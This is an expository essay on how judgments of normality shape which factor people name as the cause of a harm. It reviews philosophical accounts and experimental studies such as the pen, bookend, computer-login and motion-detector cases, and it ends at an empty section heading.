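# Normality judgments and causal selection in everyday attributions of harm

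## The problem of picking out one cause

Causal selection is the everyday practice of naming one or a few of the many factors behind an outcome as its cause and leaving the rest as background. People who ask what started a forest fire expect to hear about a careless cigarette, not the oxygen in the air, although the fire needed both. Philosophers have discussed the practice since at least the nineteenth century, mostly to set it aside. In the 2000s some of them began to run experiments on it and found that people choose partly by what they consider normal. People are more likely to call an event the cause if it breaks a rule. The choice matters most when the outcome is a harm, since saying who harmed someone usually means saying whose conduct caused the damage.

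In the best-known case in this research, the receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but faculty members should buy their own. In practice both groups take pens, and the receptionist has e-mailed the faculty several times to remind them of the rule. One Monday morning an assistant runs into Professor Smith by the desk, and each takes a pen. Later that day the receptionist has to write down an important message and finds no pens left.

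Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser published an experiment in 2008 in which 18 undergraduates read this story, according to Bebb and Beebee's *Causal selection and egalitarianism*. Each student saw either "Professor Smith caused the problem" or "The administrative assistant caused the problem" and rated it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 5.2 for the professor and 2.8 for the assistant, according to Hitchcock and Knobe's *Cause and Norm* (2009), so the students on the whole agreed that the professor caused the problem and disagreed that the assistant did. No student had to compare the two sentences, so the wording did not push anyone into choosing between the two people. A sample of 18 would prove little alone, but many later teams have found the same pattern with larger groups and other stories. Bebb and Beebee count it among the most robust results in experimental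 philosophy, the field that tests philosophers' claims about ordinary concepts on ordinary people.

The ratings are odd because the two acts played the same causal role. The story makes sense only if the desk held enough pens for one taker but not for two. If either the professor or the assistant had not taken a pen, the receptionist would have had one.

### What depends on what

A structural equation makes the point exact. It gives the value of one variable in terms of the variables on which it directly depends. Let P be 1 if the professor takes a pen and 0 if he does not, let A do the same for the assistant, and let N be 1 if no pen is left. Then the whole story is one line:

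N = P ∧ A

The sign ∧ means "and", so N is 1 only when P and A are both 1, as they were on that Monday. If either had been 0, N would have been 0. Swapping P and A would not change the equation. The department's rule about pens isn't in the equation and doesn't need to be, because the pens would have run out just the same without the rule.

Equations of this kind describe causal structure, the full pattern of which events depend on which others, and don't mark any event as more important. The pen story has a conjunctive structure, in which the outcome occurs only if all of the factors are present. In a disjunctive structure, any one of the factors is enough. Livengood and Rose (2016), in *Experimental Philosophy and Causal Attribution*, describe two clowns, Bozo and Zobo, who hand out balloons in a park where every child smiles if and only if she gets a balloon from a clown. If S stands for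 a child's smile, and B and Z for her getting a balloon from Bozo and from Zobo, then S = B ∨ Z, where ∨ means "or". If both clowns give a child a balloon, she would still have smiled if only one of them had.

Now suppose that Bozo gives little Suzy a balloon and Zobo does not. Both clowns still belong to the causal structure, because a balloon from Zobo would also have made her smile. But only Bozo made her smile. That is a judgment of actual causation, the relation between one particular event and a particular outcome it brought about. Nobody would dispute the verdict on Bozo, yet actual causation is surprisingly hard to extract from the equations. Hitchcock (2007), in *Three Concepts of Causation*, uses a murder to show why. An assassin poisons the king's coffee, and a backup stands ready to do it if the assassin does not. With A for the assassin's act, B for the backup's and D for the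 death, the model is:

A = 1
B = ¬A
D = A ∨ B

The sign ¬ means "not". The actual values are A = 1, B = 0 and D = 1. If A were 0, B would be 1, so D would still be 1. The king's death therefore did not depend on what the assassin did, yet everyone would say that the assassin caused it. We can correctly work out from the equations what would have happened if any of the variables had been different, but none of the equations states that the assassin killed the king.

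Philosophers have proposed several more sophisticated rules that take equations as input and return the actual causes. Livengood and Rose explain the main obstacle to such rules with a pair of cases. In one, Billy and Suzy throw rocks at a window at the same moment, both rocks hit, and the window breaks. In the other, a killer plans to poison a man's coffee but decides against it. A bodyguard who doesn't know this puts an antidote in the cup, and the man drinks the coffee and lives. The window breaks if Billy's rock hits or Suzy's does, and the man lives if the killer holds back or the bodyguard adds the antidote. Both cases have the form of the clown story, an "or" with two inputs, and both inputs are present in each. Yet most people would say that Billy and Suzy each broke the window, and many would deny that the bodyguard saved anybody. A rule that uses only the equations has to treat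 the two cases alike, so many researchers add something to the structure, usually a distinction between the default state and a departure from it.

### Equal causes

In the pen story, the assistant clearly made a difference by taking a pen, yet people decline to call her a cause. The problem arises even without backup killers or wasted antidotes. A long line of philosophers took people's answers to show only that ordinary talk about causes is careless.

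John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement of the problem in his *System of Logic*, in the chapter *Of the Law of Universal Causation*. A man eats a certain dish and dies, and people say that the dish killed him. But the dish kills only in combination with a particular bodily constitution, state of health, and perhaps even state of the atmosphere. Mill concluded that the real cause is "the whole of these antecedents", and that nobody has a right to give the name to one of them alone. He thought people make this mistake because eating is an event, while the man's constitution had been there for years. The eating seems closer to the death because it came last and completed the set of conditions.

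Mill thought that people sometimes pick a condition other than the last event. In one of his examples, a stone thrown into water sinks only if the earth exists, the stone is near enough for the earth's pull to outweigh that of other bodies, and the stone is heavier than an equal volume of water. People may call any of these the cause, depending on what they have in mind, so Mill called the choice "capricious". Another of his examples comes close to the subject of harm. A chairman breaks a tie in a legislature, and people say that he caused everything that followed from the law. His vote contributed no more than any other vote in favour, but Mill wrote that people single him out to "insist on his individual responsibility".

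Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, gave a slightly different version of the view. He counted one event as a cause of another if the second would not have occurred without the first, or if a chain of such dependences leads from the first to the second. The chains let the theory handle cases like the assassin's. Lewis recognized that people then select among the causes, and he listed some of the kinds they prefer, such as abnormal ones, those under human control, those they think good or bad, or simply those they want to talk about. He offered no account of this "invidious discrimination", since he was asking what makes an event a cause at all.

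Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* calls this unselective sense of the word "egalitarian". In this sense, a complete list of the causes of a forest fire includes the oxygen and the dry wood along with the lightning. If Hall's theory counted the big bang among the causes of today's snowfall, he would not consider it an objection that people explaining the snow would never mention the big bang. He thought this objection confuses the egalitarian sense with a narrower one, in which a cause has to stand out in some way.

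The egalitarian view gives the same causal status to every factor an outcome depended on. Mill kept the word "cause" for the complete set of factors, so for him neither the professor nor the assistant is the cause of the missing pens. Lewis and Hall applied the word to every member of the set, which makes each of them a cause. Nobody who holds the egalitarian view can take the students' ratings at face value. Either the students made a mistake, or they knew that the assistant was also a cause and used their ratings to express something else, such as whom they would bother to mention.

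### Causes as departures from the normal

In *Causation in the Law*, the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that courts rely on the same distinction between causes and mere conditions that people use outside court, and they tried to work out its principles. Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, condenses their account into three requirements for calling a factor a cause when the effect would not have occurred without it.

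To count as the cause, a factor must first be either a voluntary human act or an abnormal condition, meaning one that is not part of the usual state or working of the thing in question. When an arsonist burns down a house, the arsonist's act is a cause and the oxygen is only a condition. When a car crashes because its brakes fail, the brake failure is a cause and the running engine is not, even though the car would not have crashed with its engine off. What is abnormal depends on the place, so oxygen can be the cause of a fire in a laboratory built to be free of it.

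The factor picked out as the cause must also be abnormal from the point of view of the person who asks. Hart and Honoré imagined a famine in India. A peasant blames the drought, because the government's food policy has always been the same. An official of a world food authority blames the government for not building up reserves, because other governments do and droughts happen everywhere. The two may agree on every fact about what the famine depended on.

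Finally, a later act or coincidence must not break the connection. A man throws a lighted cigarette into dry bracken, and just as the flames are dying, a stranger pours petrol on them. The forest burns down, and on this account the stranger, not the smoker, caused its destruction.

Lipton admired the account but thought its demand for abnormality too strict. It is normal for old people to die of pneumonia, yet pneumonia is still what kills them. If a man with a stomach ulcer gets indigestion from parsnips, the parsnips explain it even if he eats them at every meal. These examples show that a normal event can be a cause. They are weaker evidence against the more modest idea that the pen experiment tests, which is that people tend to pick the abnormal factor when several factors were all necessary.

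The pen story is a harder case than arson because both people acted voluntarily. Both therefore meet the part of Hart and Honoré's requirement that deals with human acts, so the difference between them has to come from normality. The professor stands out for breaking a rule, not for doing something unusual, since faculty in the story typically take pens too. Hitchcock and Knobe therefore use a broad notion of normality: the degree to which an event fits both what usually happens and what is supposed to happen.

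They think the egalitarian attitude is right for causal structure, where the professor and the assistant have equal status, but wrong for actual causation. If the concept of actual causation were egalitarian too, they argue, it would be hard to see why anyone should have it, because the causal structure would already contain all the important information and people could simply talk about what depended on what. Hitchcock had gone further two years earlier. He suggested that there are two sound notions, the causal structure that scientists model and the selective, partly evaluative notion that people use for praise and blame. He suspected that the philosophers' egalitarian relation between single events was an unstable compromise between them that everyone could do without.

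### Why harm calls for a choice

If the receptionist's missing pen counts as a minor harm, we can ask who harmed her. The professor and the assistant each took a pen, but the outcome also depended on the caller who rang that afternoon, on whoever decided how many pens to order, and on the receptionist herself, who kept the pens within everyone's reach. A complete list of causes would also include the pen manufacturer and the parents of everyone already on it. If harming someone just meant being one of the causes in Hall's sense, all of them would have harmed her, and naming them all would be a true but useless answer to the question.

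Failures to act make the list even longer. Bebb and Beebee discuss a man, Jack, who promises to water his neighbour's houseplant but forgets and watches television instead. The plant dies. The Queen, who had never heard of the plant, was also watching television that day. The plant would have lived if either of them had watered it, yet the neighbour has a complaint against Jack but not the Queen. Dependence alone cannot explain why, since the plant's death depended on both omissions in the same way. The obvious difference is that Jack had promised to water it.

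A usable answer to "Who harmed her?" therefore has to set some contributing factors aside. Lawyers do this routinely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* distinguishes using causal language to explain an outcome from using it to attribute responsibility to an agent, and describes both uses as selective. Picking out the cause is a step toward a verdict about responsibility, but the entry adds that in law, causing a harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for being responsible for it. An employer may have to pay for what an employee did, and an owner for what a dog did.

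Egalitarians have a fair reply, which Bebb and Beebee make on behalf of the courts. Before a judge decides whether a careless defendant is culpable, it may help to know what the carelessness led to, described without already judging the defendant. Otherwise the reasoning risks being circular, since the professor would be at fault because he caused the problem, and would count as its cause because he was at fault. But a neutral list of causes is only the start of an answer for the person who was harmed. She wants to know whose conduct was to blame, and the list includes both the professor and the assistant without distinguishing between them.

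The same question arises for artificial intelligence. Suppose an AI system came to model causes purely mechanistically, representing only what depends on what and treating no event as proper, improper or expected of anyone. Would it still attribute a harm to particular agents or events, or to every contributing factor?

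## How people judge what is normal

People judge what is normal by several different standards, which Hitchcock and Knobe distinguish in *Cause and Norm*. We need to know these standards to see what a purely mechanistic model lacks by leaving normality out.

### Three kinds of norm

A statistical norm is a regularity in what usually happens. An unusually cold day for the time of year departs from a statistical norm, though nobody has done anything wrong. A prescriptive norm is a standard for what ought to happen, such as the convention that you don't interrupt a speaker. Moral rules, laws and institutional policies are also prescriptive norms. The department's rule about pens is a policy. Taking a pen isn't wrong in itself, but Hitchcock and Knobe think that a fair and useful policy can create a moral obligation to follow it.

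A norm of proper functioning is a standard for how a machine, an organism or an organisation should work. Hitchcock and Knobe describe a machine that short-circuits only if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. The black wire is supposed to touch the battery and the red wire is not, so if both do, the red wire is out of place, though it would be odd to call its position bad in any deep sense. Some rules for people are more like the machine's design than like morality. Hitchcock and Knobe imagine a company with rich, corrupt owners that makes dolls too expensive for most families. A worker there who ignores a production rule may do nothing morally wrong, but the factory no longer runs as it should.

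These norms can easily conflict, as they do when the professor takes a pen, but Hitchcock and Knobe claim that people combine them into one overall degree of normality. They point out that when we call a person abnormal, we rarely mean only that she is unusual or only that she falls short of some standard. They suggest that combining the norms is a useful shortcut because each is a rough guide to the other. People often choose the option they think best, so a good option is also a likely one, and an option that many people choose is probably not terrible. A single representation could therefore work fairly well for both predicting and evaluating behaviour.

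### Between the average and the ideal

Hitchcock and Knobe argued, mainly from examples, that people combine the average and the ideal into one judgment of what is normal. In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe (2017) tested this directly by asking 92 people, recruited online, about 20 everyday quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. About a third guessed the average amount, a third gave the ideal amount, and a third said what amount was normal. Each person answered only one kind of question, so nobody could place the normal amount between answers they had already given for the average and the ideal.

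The mean answers for television were 4.00 hours for the average, 2.34 for the ideal and 3.03 for the normal amount. So people thought that the average person watches an abnormally large amount of television. Here are some of the other answers:

| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies a person tells in a week | 24.25 | 2.75 | 8.43 |
| Students who cheat on an exam (%) | 34.64 | 3.50 | 15.97 |
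| Middle school students who suffer bullying (%) | 27.59 | 2.31 | 27.26 |
| Minutes a doctor runs late | 17.78 | 3.97 | 18.47 |
| Books a person reads in a year | 10.07 | 26.15 | 9.90 |

The amount people judged normal fell between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 quantities (70%), compared with about a third expected by chance. Bear and Knobe also used a regression, a statistical model that predicts one quantity from others, to measure how much the average and the ideal each contributed to the normal amount. Both contributed, but the average had about twice the weight of the ideal (0.70 against 0.33).

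The six exceptions show that what people consider normal isn't always a compromise between the average and the ideal. For example, people thought that almost no doctor should be late, but they put the normal delay slightly above the average one. Only about 30 people answered each question, so some exceptions could be due to chance, and three disappeared when Bear and Knobe repeated the study with a larger group. Because the other three remained, they concluded that something besides the average and the ideal must affect what people consider normal, perhaps the most common value or some other statistic.

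The first study's results might have depended on the word "normal", so Bear and Knobe ran another study without it. They gave 101 other people amounts chosen at random and asked whether each was large or small. For television, the ratings crossed from small to large at 3.83 hours, a little below the average guess of 4.00. The ideal had far less influence than in the first study, with a weight of 0.04 against 0.97 for the average. Its influence was clearer when people rated how good an example of its kind something was. They considered a sweet grandmother who knits and tells stories a better example of a grandmother than one who loves her grandchildren but sometimes gets grumpy, although they rated the grumpy one as more average.

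Bear and Knobe invented a hunting tool called a stagnar to test whether learning what is good changes what people consider normal, which the evidence above does not show. They showed 302 people 100 stagnars of different lengths for a second each, with a letter grade for how well each one worked. Some people saw mostly short stagnars and others mostly long ones, and the length that earned the best grade varied from person to person. Afterwards, some participants adjusted a slider to make a normal stagnar, and both the typical length and the best length shifted their answers. The rest used the slider to make an average stagnar, and their answers did not move toward the best length, so the grades had not simply distorted people's memory of what was common. The effect was modest, with the average and the ideal together explaining only 15% of the variation in the lengths that people called normal.

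### Which alternatives come to mind

Hitchcock and Knobe think that normality affects causal judgments by influencing which alternatives people consider. Suppose a journal rejects a paper because the reviewer believes nobody should use the word "and" more than three times on a page. The paper's writers will immediately think about what an ordinary reviewer would have done. They could also imagine the reviewer writing a pop song about their paper, but they won't unless someone asks them to. People readily imagine a normal event in place of an abnormal one, but seldom the reverse.

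Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed in *Norm Theory* (1986) that people judge an event against the alternatives it brings to mind, as well as against their prior expectations. Some of these alternatives come from memories of similar occasions and others from imagining how things might have gone. The event seems normal if it resembles them and abnormal if it stands out. Hitchcock and Knobe reverse this order, holding that people consider the alternatives because the event is abnormal. Both could be true, since a sense that something went wrong may prompt people to imagine it going right, which in turn makes what happened look stranger.

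Kahneman and Amos Tversky had already run the best-known experiment on this in 1982. Participants read that Mr Jones was driving home from work when a teenager on drugs ran a red light in a truck and killed him. In one version of the story, Mr Jones had left work early to run errands and taken his normal route. In the other, he had left his normal route for a scenic drive along the lake. Each version mentioned that he sometimes made the change described in the other. Participants then read that his family and friends often thought "if only...", and they completed the sentence. Those who read that he had left early mostly wished that he had left at his regular time, and hardly any wished that he had taken the scenic route. Those who read about the scenic drive mostly wished that he had taken his regular route. In either version, a change of route or of departure time would have kept him away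 from the truck, but most people chose the change that made his day more ordinary.

The same preference appears when the norm is about what is desirable. In an unpublished study by D. Read, which Hitchcock and Knobe cite, one person wins a hand of cards and participants complete the sentence "The outcome would have been different if...". They were much more likely to imagine a better losing hand than a worse winning one.

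A wish is still some way from a causal judgment. Mr Jones's family may wish that he had left on time, but it would be strange to say that he caused his own death by leaving early. Hitchcock and Knobe propose that people call an event a cause if a relevant alternative to it would have changed the outcome, and leaving at the regular time seems to qualify. They can answer that normality is comparative. Leaving work early is slightly unusual, whereas driving a truck through a red light on drugs is rare, illegal and dangerous, so the truck driver is by far the better candidate. (Some formal models turn the idea into a calculation, in which people sample alternatives and the normal ones come up more often.)

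### When norms conflict

In the original pen story, the professor and the assistant differ only in whether they are allowed to take pens. Roxborough (2016), in *Putting the Folk Back in Folk Psychology*, describes a 2009 experiment with Jill Cumby that set frequency against the rule. In their version, the assistants typically do not take pens, although they are allowed to, while the professors still do. Students at York University in Canada rated the usual two sentences on a scale from −3 to +3. The average was 0.9 for the professor and −0.98 for the assistant, so the rule affected the ratings more than frequency did.

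Roxborough and Cumby expected the assistant's unusual behaviour to at least raise her rating compared with Knobe and Fraser's experiment, but it didn't. Agreement about the professor was lower than in the earlier experiment, which they took as evidence that frequency has some effect. This evidence is weak because they made the comparison only after their prediction had failed, and because the comparison was between Canadian students and 18 American ones. Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012), in *Two types of typicality*, repeated the comparison with 151 people and found that frequency made no significant difference to either rating.

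Sytsma and colleagues also noticed that "usual" can mean usual for a group or usual for an individual. Suppose that 90% of the philosophy professors at a university almost never smoke during seminar breaks and the other 10% almost always do. A smoker who lights up during a break is doing something unusual for a professor there but usual for her. The pen story mentions only what professors and assistants do as groups, so the researchers rewrote it to describe the habits of the two individuals.

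This time frequency mattered, but in the opposite direction from what Hitchcock and Knobe would predict. People were more likely to say that someone caused the problem if he regularly took pens. Habit even mattered more than breaking the rule. When a professor who rarely took pens broke the rule, and an assistant who regularly took them had permission, people agreed more that the assistant caused the problem than that the professor did.

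The pens run out some hours after the two people take them, which could have affected this result because a habitual pen-taker might well have come back for more. Sytsma and colleagues therefore removed the delay from the story and tested it on 198 new people, with the same result. In a last study with 760 people, they varied the habits of the groups and of the individuals at once, and only the individuals' habits made a difference. They propose that people use "caused" to express something close to responsibility. A habitual jaywalker seems more to blame for an accident than an occasional one, because the habit made an eventual accident more likely.

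### One notion or several

Hitchcock and Knobe's account relies on a single scale, but they don't say how to weigh rarity against wrongness on it. Until somebody does, the account is compatible with either result in Roxborough and Cumby's version of the story, so the students' answers give it little support. The results about habits are a bigger problem for it, because rarity should make an act more of a cause, never less, however much weight rarity is given.

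A defender might explain the judgments about the professor by saying that a habit of breaking a rule is worse than a single lapse, so the habitual offender's act is more abnormal overall. That doesn't explain the judgments about the assistant, who had permission. Habits also had the same effect on the 167 people who read a version that didn't mention the rule. A better defense is that all of these experiments used versions of one story about pens, and responsibility may matter more there than it does with, say, faulty wires.

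Bear and Knobe's results don't settle the matter either, because they measured what people consider normal, not what people consider a cause. They also conceded that people might store the average and the ideal separately and combine them each time they judge what is normal. They doubted this, partly because people use words like "normal" and "weird" so often that constant recalculation would be wasteful. Another reason was that people can learn that something is normal without learning that it is common or good. Bear and Knobe also cited an experiment in which children heard that the members of a group eat orange berries and inferred that it would be wrong for a member to eat another kind. That inference is easier to understand if children have one notion that covers both what is usual and what is right.

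Bebb (2021), in *A New Normal for Accounts of Causation*, complains that philosophers who explain causal selection by normality seldom analyse what normality is. Bebb defends the view that "normal" has the same meaning in its statistical and prescriptive uses. Even if it does, there may be no single scale of normality. "Big" means the same thing whether applied to height or weight, yet there may be no answer to whether a tall thin man is bigger than a short fat one. Normality may be similar, in which case people could agree on every relevant norm and still have no settled answer about which of two acts was less normal.

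### Whose norms

In the pen experiments the story states the rule, so every reader can apply the same one, but on moral questions people bring their own rules. *Moral appraisals affect doing/allowing judgments* (Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2008) found in two experiments that people are more likely to describe morally bad behaviour as actively doing something than as passively allowing it. According to Hitchcock and Knobe, pro-life and pro-choice people gave different causal judgments about acts intended to bring about the death of a fetus. If a doctor only allowed a death, it is natural to look for its cause somewhere else, although the difference between doing and allowing is not quite the difference between a cause and a background condition.

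Views on euthanasia and organ donation have a similar effect. In *Moral Evaluations of Organ Transplantation Influence Judgments of Death and Causation*, participants read about a patient whose death they could attribute to a car accident alone or to both the accident and a surgeon. Those who thought less favourably of euthanasia were more likely to include the surgeon, and those who thought more favourably of organ donation were more likely to name only the accident. Each attitude accounted for only about 3 or 4% of the variation in answers.

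People therefore agree on causes only to the extent that they share the norms behind their choices. Two people who disagree about how often surgeons do something can look up the figures, but the figures won't settle whether surgeons should do it, so the two may go on naming different causes for the same death. When a story supplies no norm, people may not select a cause at all. Sytsma and colleagues gave 183 people the pen story without the rule and varied only how often professors and assistants took pens. People did not rate the professor and the assistant significantly differently in any version.

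## How norms shift causal judgments in experiments

When a story includes a norm, breaking it can raise or lower causal judgments, depending on the causal structure. It can also change judgments about the causal role of someone who broke no norm.

The original pen experiment compared ratings of two different people, a professor and an assistant. A cleaner test keeps the person the same and changes only the rule. Jonathan Phillips and others ran such a test in 2015, using a version of the story in which professors may take pens as freely as assistants and the receptionist's e-mails remind everyone of this. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) reports that readers of this version were significantly less inclined to say that the professor caused the problem. This effect is abnormal inflation, in which people judge a factor in a conjunctive structure to be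 more of a cause when it is abnormal.

### When somebody else breaks the rule

In Carter v. Towne (1870), the defendant had sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid it where they knew the child could find it, and the child was injured. The court decided that the seller had not caused the injuries, because the mother and aunt had been negligent, even though the seller would have done the same thing if they had been careful. In *Causal superseding*, Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues (2015) ran four experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to test whether ordinary people reason the same way.

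In the first experiment, Sue buys the left bookend of a pair from an antique store, and Bill either buys or steals the right one from a friend. The 60 participants rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that each person caused the two of them to possess the pair. Bill's average was 5.97 when he stole his bookend and 4.80 when he bought it, another case of inflation. Sue did the same thing in both versions, but her average was 3.37 when Bill stole and 4.40 when he bought. This is supersession, in which people judge a factor in a conjunctive structure to be less of a cause when another factor is abnormal.

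Kominsky and colleagues had meant the outcome of their first experiment to be neutral, but participants thought it rather bad to own a pair of bookends when one was stolen. They may have lowered Sue's causal rating to excuse her. The second experiment, with 120 participants, therefore varied the outcome. Billy and Suzy log in to their company's central computer at the same moment, which unexpectedly deletes e-mails containing either dangerous viruses or important customer information. In half of the versions, the company has forbidden Billy to log in at that time. Suzy's average causal rating was 2.13 when Billy broke the rule and 4.12 when he didn't. It was also lower when he broke the rule (2.90 against 4.27) among participants who read about the deleted viruses, which they considered a very good outcome. Suzy didn't need an excuse for helping to delete viruses, so a wish to excuse her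 can't explain the drop.

Kominsky and colleagues explain supersession by the alternatives people imagine. If Billy shouldn't be at the computer, people readily imagine him staying away, and then Suzy's log-in would have had no effect. Her act was enough only because Billy did something he shouldn't have. A simpler explanation is that people divide a fixed amount of causation between Billy and Suzy, so the more they assign to him, the less they assign to her. The two explanations make different predictions in a disjunctive structure, where Suzy's act would have been enough without Billy's.

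The third experiment used a motion detector in an office to distinguish between the two explanations. Suzy is supposed to come in at 9 am, and Billy is either supposed to come in then too or has been told to stay away. Both arrive at 9 and the detector goes off. When it took two people to set off the detector, Suzy's average causal rating was 2.46 if Billy had disobeyed and 4.11 if he hadn't. When one person was enough, Billy's disobedience made almost no difference to her rating (4.53 against 4.62). The results, from 234 people, fit the explanation by alternatives but not the one by shares.

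The same pattern appeared in a game of chance, where no one broke a rule. Alex flips a coin and rolls two dice at the same time. In one version, he needs heads and a total above 2, which has a 35 in 36 chance. In another, he needs heads and a total above 11, which has a 1 in 36 chance. He gets heads and rolls a 12, so he wins in both versions. After exclusions, 107 participants rated whether Alex won because of the coin flip. The average rating was 5.19 when the dice were almost certain to succeed and 2.88 when they were very unlikely to. When either heads or a high enough roll was sufficient to win, the averages were 4.27 and 4.46, which do not differ significantly.

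### Abnormal deflation

Icard and colleagues tested how breaking a rule affects causal judgments about the person who breaks it. Their formula for causal strength predicted that in a disjunctive structure, breaking a rule would make a person less of a cause, which nobody had tested. They used four stories, each in a conjunctive and a disjunctive version. Suzy always behaves properly, while Billy either behaves properly or breaks a rule. In one story, he breaks the rule by entering the room with the motion detector against orders. In the others, he ignores a signal and a bridge collapses, violates company policy and information disappears from a network, or steals from a friend and a car starts. Each participant read one version of one story and rated the statement that Billy caused the outcome.

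A second experiment replaced the broken rules with unlikely events, in stories that included a dice game and a sprinkler. Icard and colleagues recruited 480 people for each experiment and analysed the answers of 426 and 370, after excluding those who misunderstood the story. The averages for the event that varied were:

| What varied | Structure | Normal | Abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Billy broke a rule | Conjunctive | 3.37 | 5.61 |
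| Whether Billy broke a rule | Disjunctive | 4.18 | 3.25 |
| Whether the event was unlikely | Conjunctive | 4.58 | 5.58 |
| Whether the event was unlikely | Disjunctive | 4.67 | 3.89 |

The drop in the disjunctive stories is called abnormal deflation. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so people leaned toward denying that the rule-breaking Billy caused the outcome, even though his action was enough to bring it about. This is hard to explain if people call someone a cause in order to blame them, since Billy is more to blame when he breaks a rule.

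Deflation is weaker than inflation. Breaking a rule added more than two points in the conjunctive stories and took away less than one in the disjunctive stories. Inflation also varied between stories, while deflation did not vary significantly. Inflation was smallest in the story with a good outcome, where the car starts. Icard and colleagues suggest that, alongside whatever produces inflation, people may be reluctant to credit a wrongdoer with something good.

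The pen experiments gave mixed evidence about whether frequency affects causal judgments, perhaps because a person's habits can suggest responsibility. A game of chance avoids that possible confound because dice have no habits. In a conjunctive structure, where both events were needed for the outcome, people judged the rarer event more of a cause, as Hitchcock and Knobe's account predicts.

Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022), in *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*, used conjunctive stories and independently varied whether each of the two causes violated a norm. They tested moral norms with 1,000 participants and norms of proper functioning, in stories about organs and machine parts, with 3,000. They again found both inflation and supersession, and the two effects depended on each other, as the same formula predicts. Applied to the pen story, this means that forbidding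 the assistant to take pens makes the professor seem less of a cause, but the drop is smaller if the professor is breaking the rule too. Equivalently, the professor's offence raises his rating more if the assistant is also breaking the rule.

### Children

If people learn to pick out abnormal causes as part of learning to blame, young children might do it first in moral stories. In *The role of prescriptive norms and knowledge in children's and adults' causal selection*, Samland, Josephs and colleagues (2016) told five-year-olds and adults a version of the pen story in which bears may take pens but hedgehogs may not. A bear and a hedgehog each take five of the ten pens, leaving none. Both age groups tended to say that the hedgehog caused the problem. When the hedgehog didn't know the rule, the children still chose it, but the adults did not.

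Ozdemir and Walker, in *Does normality influence children's causal selections?*, suspected that the children had simply matched the naughty animal with the bad outcome. At the University of California, San Diego, they designed tasks without any rule-breaking, and gave them to 96 children aged five to seven and 179 adults. In the first task, participants watched plastic-looking animated stars spin, or fail to spin, four times each. One star always worked and another worked half of the time. A big music box played only if both stars on top of it were spinning, and a small one played if at least one was. Both stars then spun, the music played, and participants had to say which star was the reason. (Other participants explained why a box had stayed silent.)

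Adults chose the abnormal cause 78% of the time in conjunctive structures and the normal cause 79% of the time in disjunctive ones, as the earlier experiments would suggest. But 31 of the 32 children chose the normal cause whatever the structure. In a second task, neither star was perfectly reliable, and 30 of 32 other children still chose the normal cause.

The last task replaced the stars with fans that pushed balls across a soccer field, so that children could see how the causes worked. In the conjunctive structure, 43% of the children now chose the abnormal cause, no different from guessing. In the disjunctive structure, 94% chose the normal one. There were 32 children in all, so the results show at most that children of this age are beginning to take structure into account.

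Across the three tasks, more than half of the children first answered "Both", as an egalitarian philosopher would. They selected a single cause only because the experimenter then asked which one they would pick if they had to choose.

### Order in time

In most of the stories so far, two people act at once. Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014), in *The good, the bad, and the timely*, varied who acted first. In their story, which Kominsky and colleagues later adapted, Alice and Zoe work for the same company, and the central computer does something unexpected when both are logged in. Reuter and colleagues recruited 2,022 people online, of whom 1,283 read one version of the story and said whether Alice, Zoe, both or neither caused the outcome, or that they were not sure.

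When nobody broke a rule and the computer only sent an empty e-mail, 81.5% of participants answered "both" if the two people logged in together. If one logged in half an hour later, 39.5% answered "both" and 43.9% named only the later person. The two logins were equally necessary in both cases.

In other versions, the company lets Alice log in only in the mornings and Zoe only in the afternoons, so that somebody is always free to answer the phone. Zoe breaks this policy by logging in at 9 am. When Alice logged in at the same time, 80.4% of participants said that Zoe alone was the cause. When Zoe logged in first and Alice followed, 62.7% still chose Zoe alone and 14.7% chose Alice alone. Without the policy, 47.7% chose Alice alone when the two logged in in that order. The broken rule therefore almost removed the tendency to choose the person who logged in last.

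Zoe broke a rule about answering the phone. The rule had nothing to do with the computer's fault, which nobody knew about, but breaking it still led people to judge her the cause. In three preregistered experiments with 1,162 people, Güver and Kneer found that breaking even an irrelevant or silly rule raised causal ratings.

Reuter and colleagues also found that, when nobody had broken a rule, many participants said that neither person had caused a harmful outcome. When Alice and Zoe logged in together and the computer deleted important customer information, only 48.6% said that both were the cause, and 43.2% said that neither was. When the outcome was the empty e-mail, only 11.1% said neither. People may hear "caused" as an accusation when something bad has happened, and be unwilling to accuse anyone who did nothing wrong.

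### Outcomes that have not happened yet

Henne, O'Neill and colleagues (2021), in *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, used short videos to study how people judge what will cause a future event. Two balls collide, one of them rolls toward a goal, and a paddle that could get in its way moves or stays still. The video stops before the ball reaches the goal. Participants then chose what "will cause the ball to reach the goal" from a list: the collision, the paddle's movement or lack of movement, the shape of a tube that the ball passes through, or some other event. The researchers told them beforehand, for example, that the balls were not supposed to collide, or that the paddle was supposed to block the tube.

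In all of the first three experiments, which had 275, 359 and 365 participants, people chose an event more often if it violated the norm. In the first experiment, the violation multiplied the odds of choosing an event by about 14 in one video but by less than 3 in another. The order of events explained part of this difference. When Henne and colleagues changed the order of the collision and the paddle's movement in the third experiment, people tended to choose whichever came later, as they had with Alice and Zoe.

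The fourth experiment mentioned no rule. Its 211 participants watched five videos of what usually happened, then one in which something unusual happened. Half saw plain balls and read that physics determined the movements, while the other half saw balls with smiley faces and read that people were controlling them. Participants again chose the unusual event as the cause more often. Those who saw faces were more inclined to say that one ball hit the other intentionally, but their choice of cause did not differ significantly from the other group's. Few participants can have wanted to blame a plain ball for reaching a goal, especially before it got there.

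### Blocking a preventer

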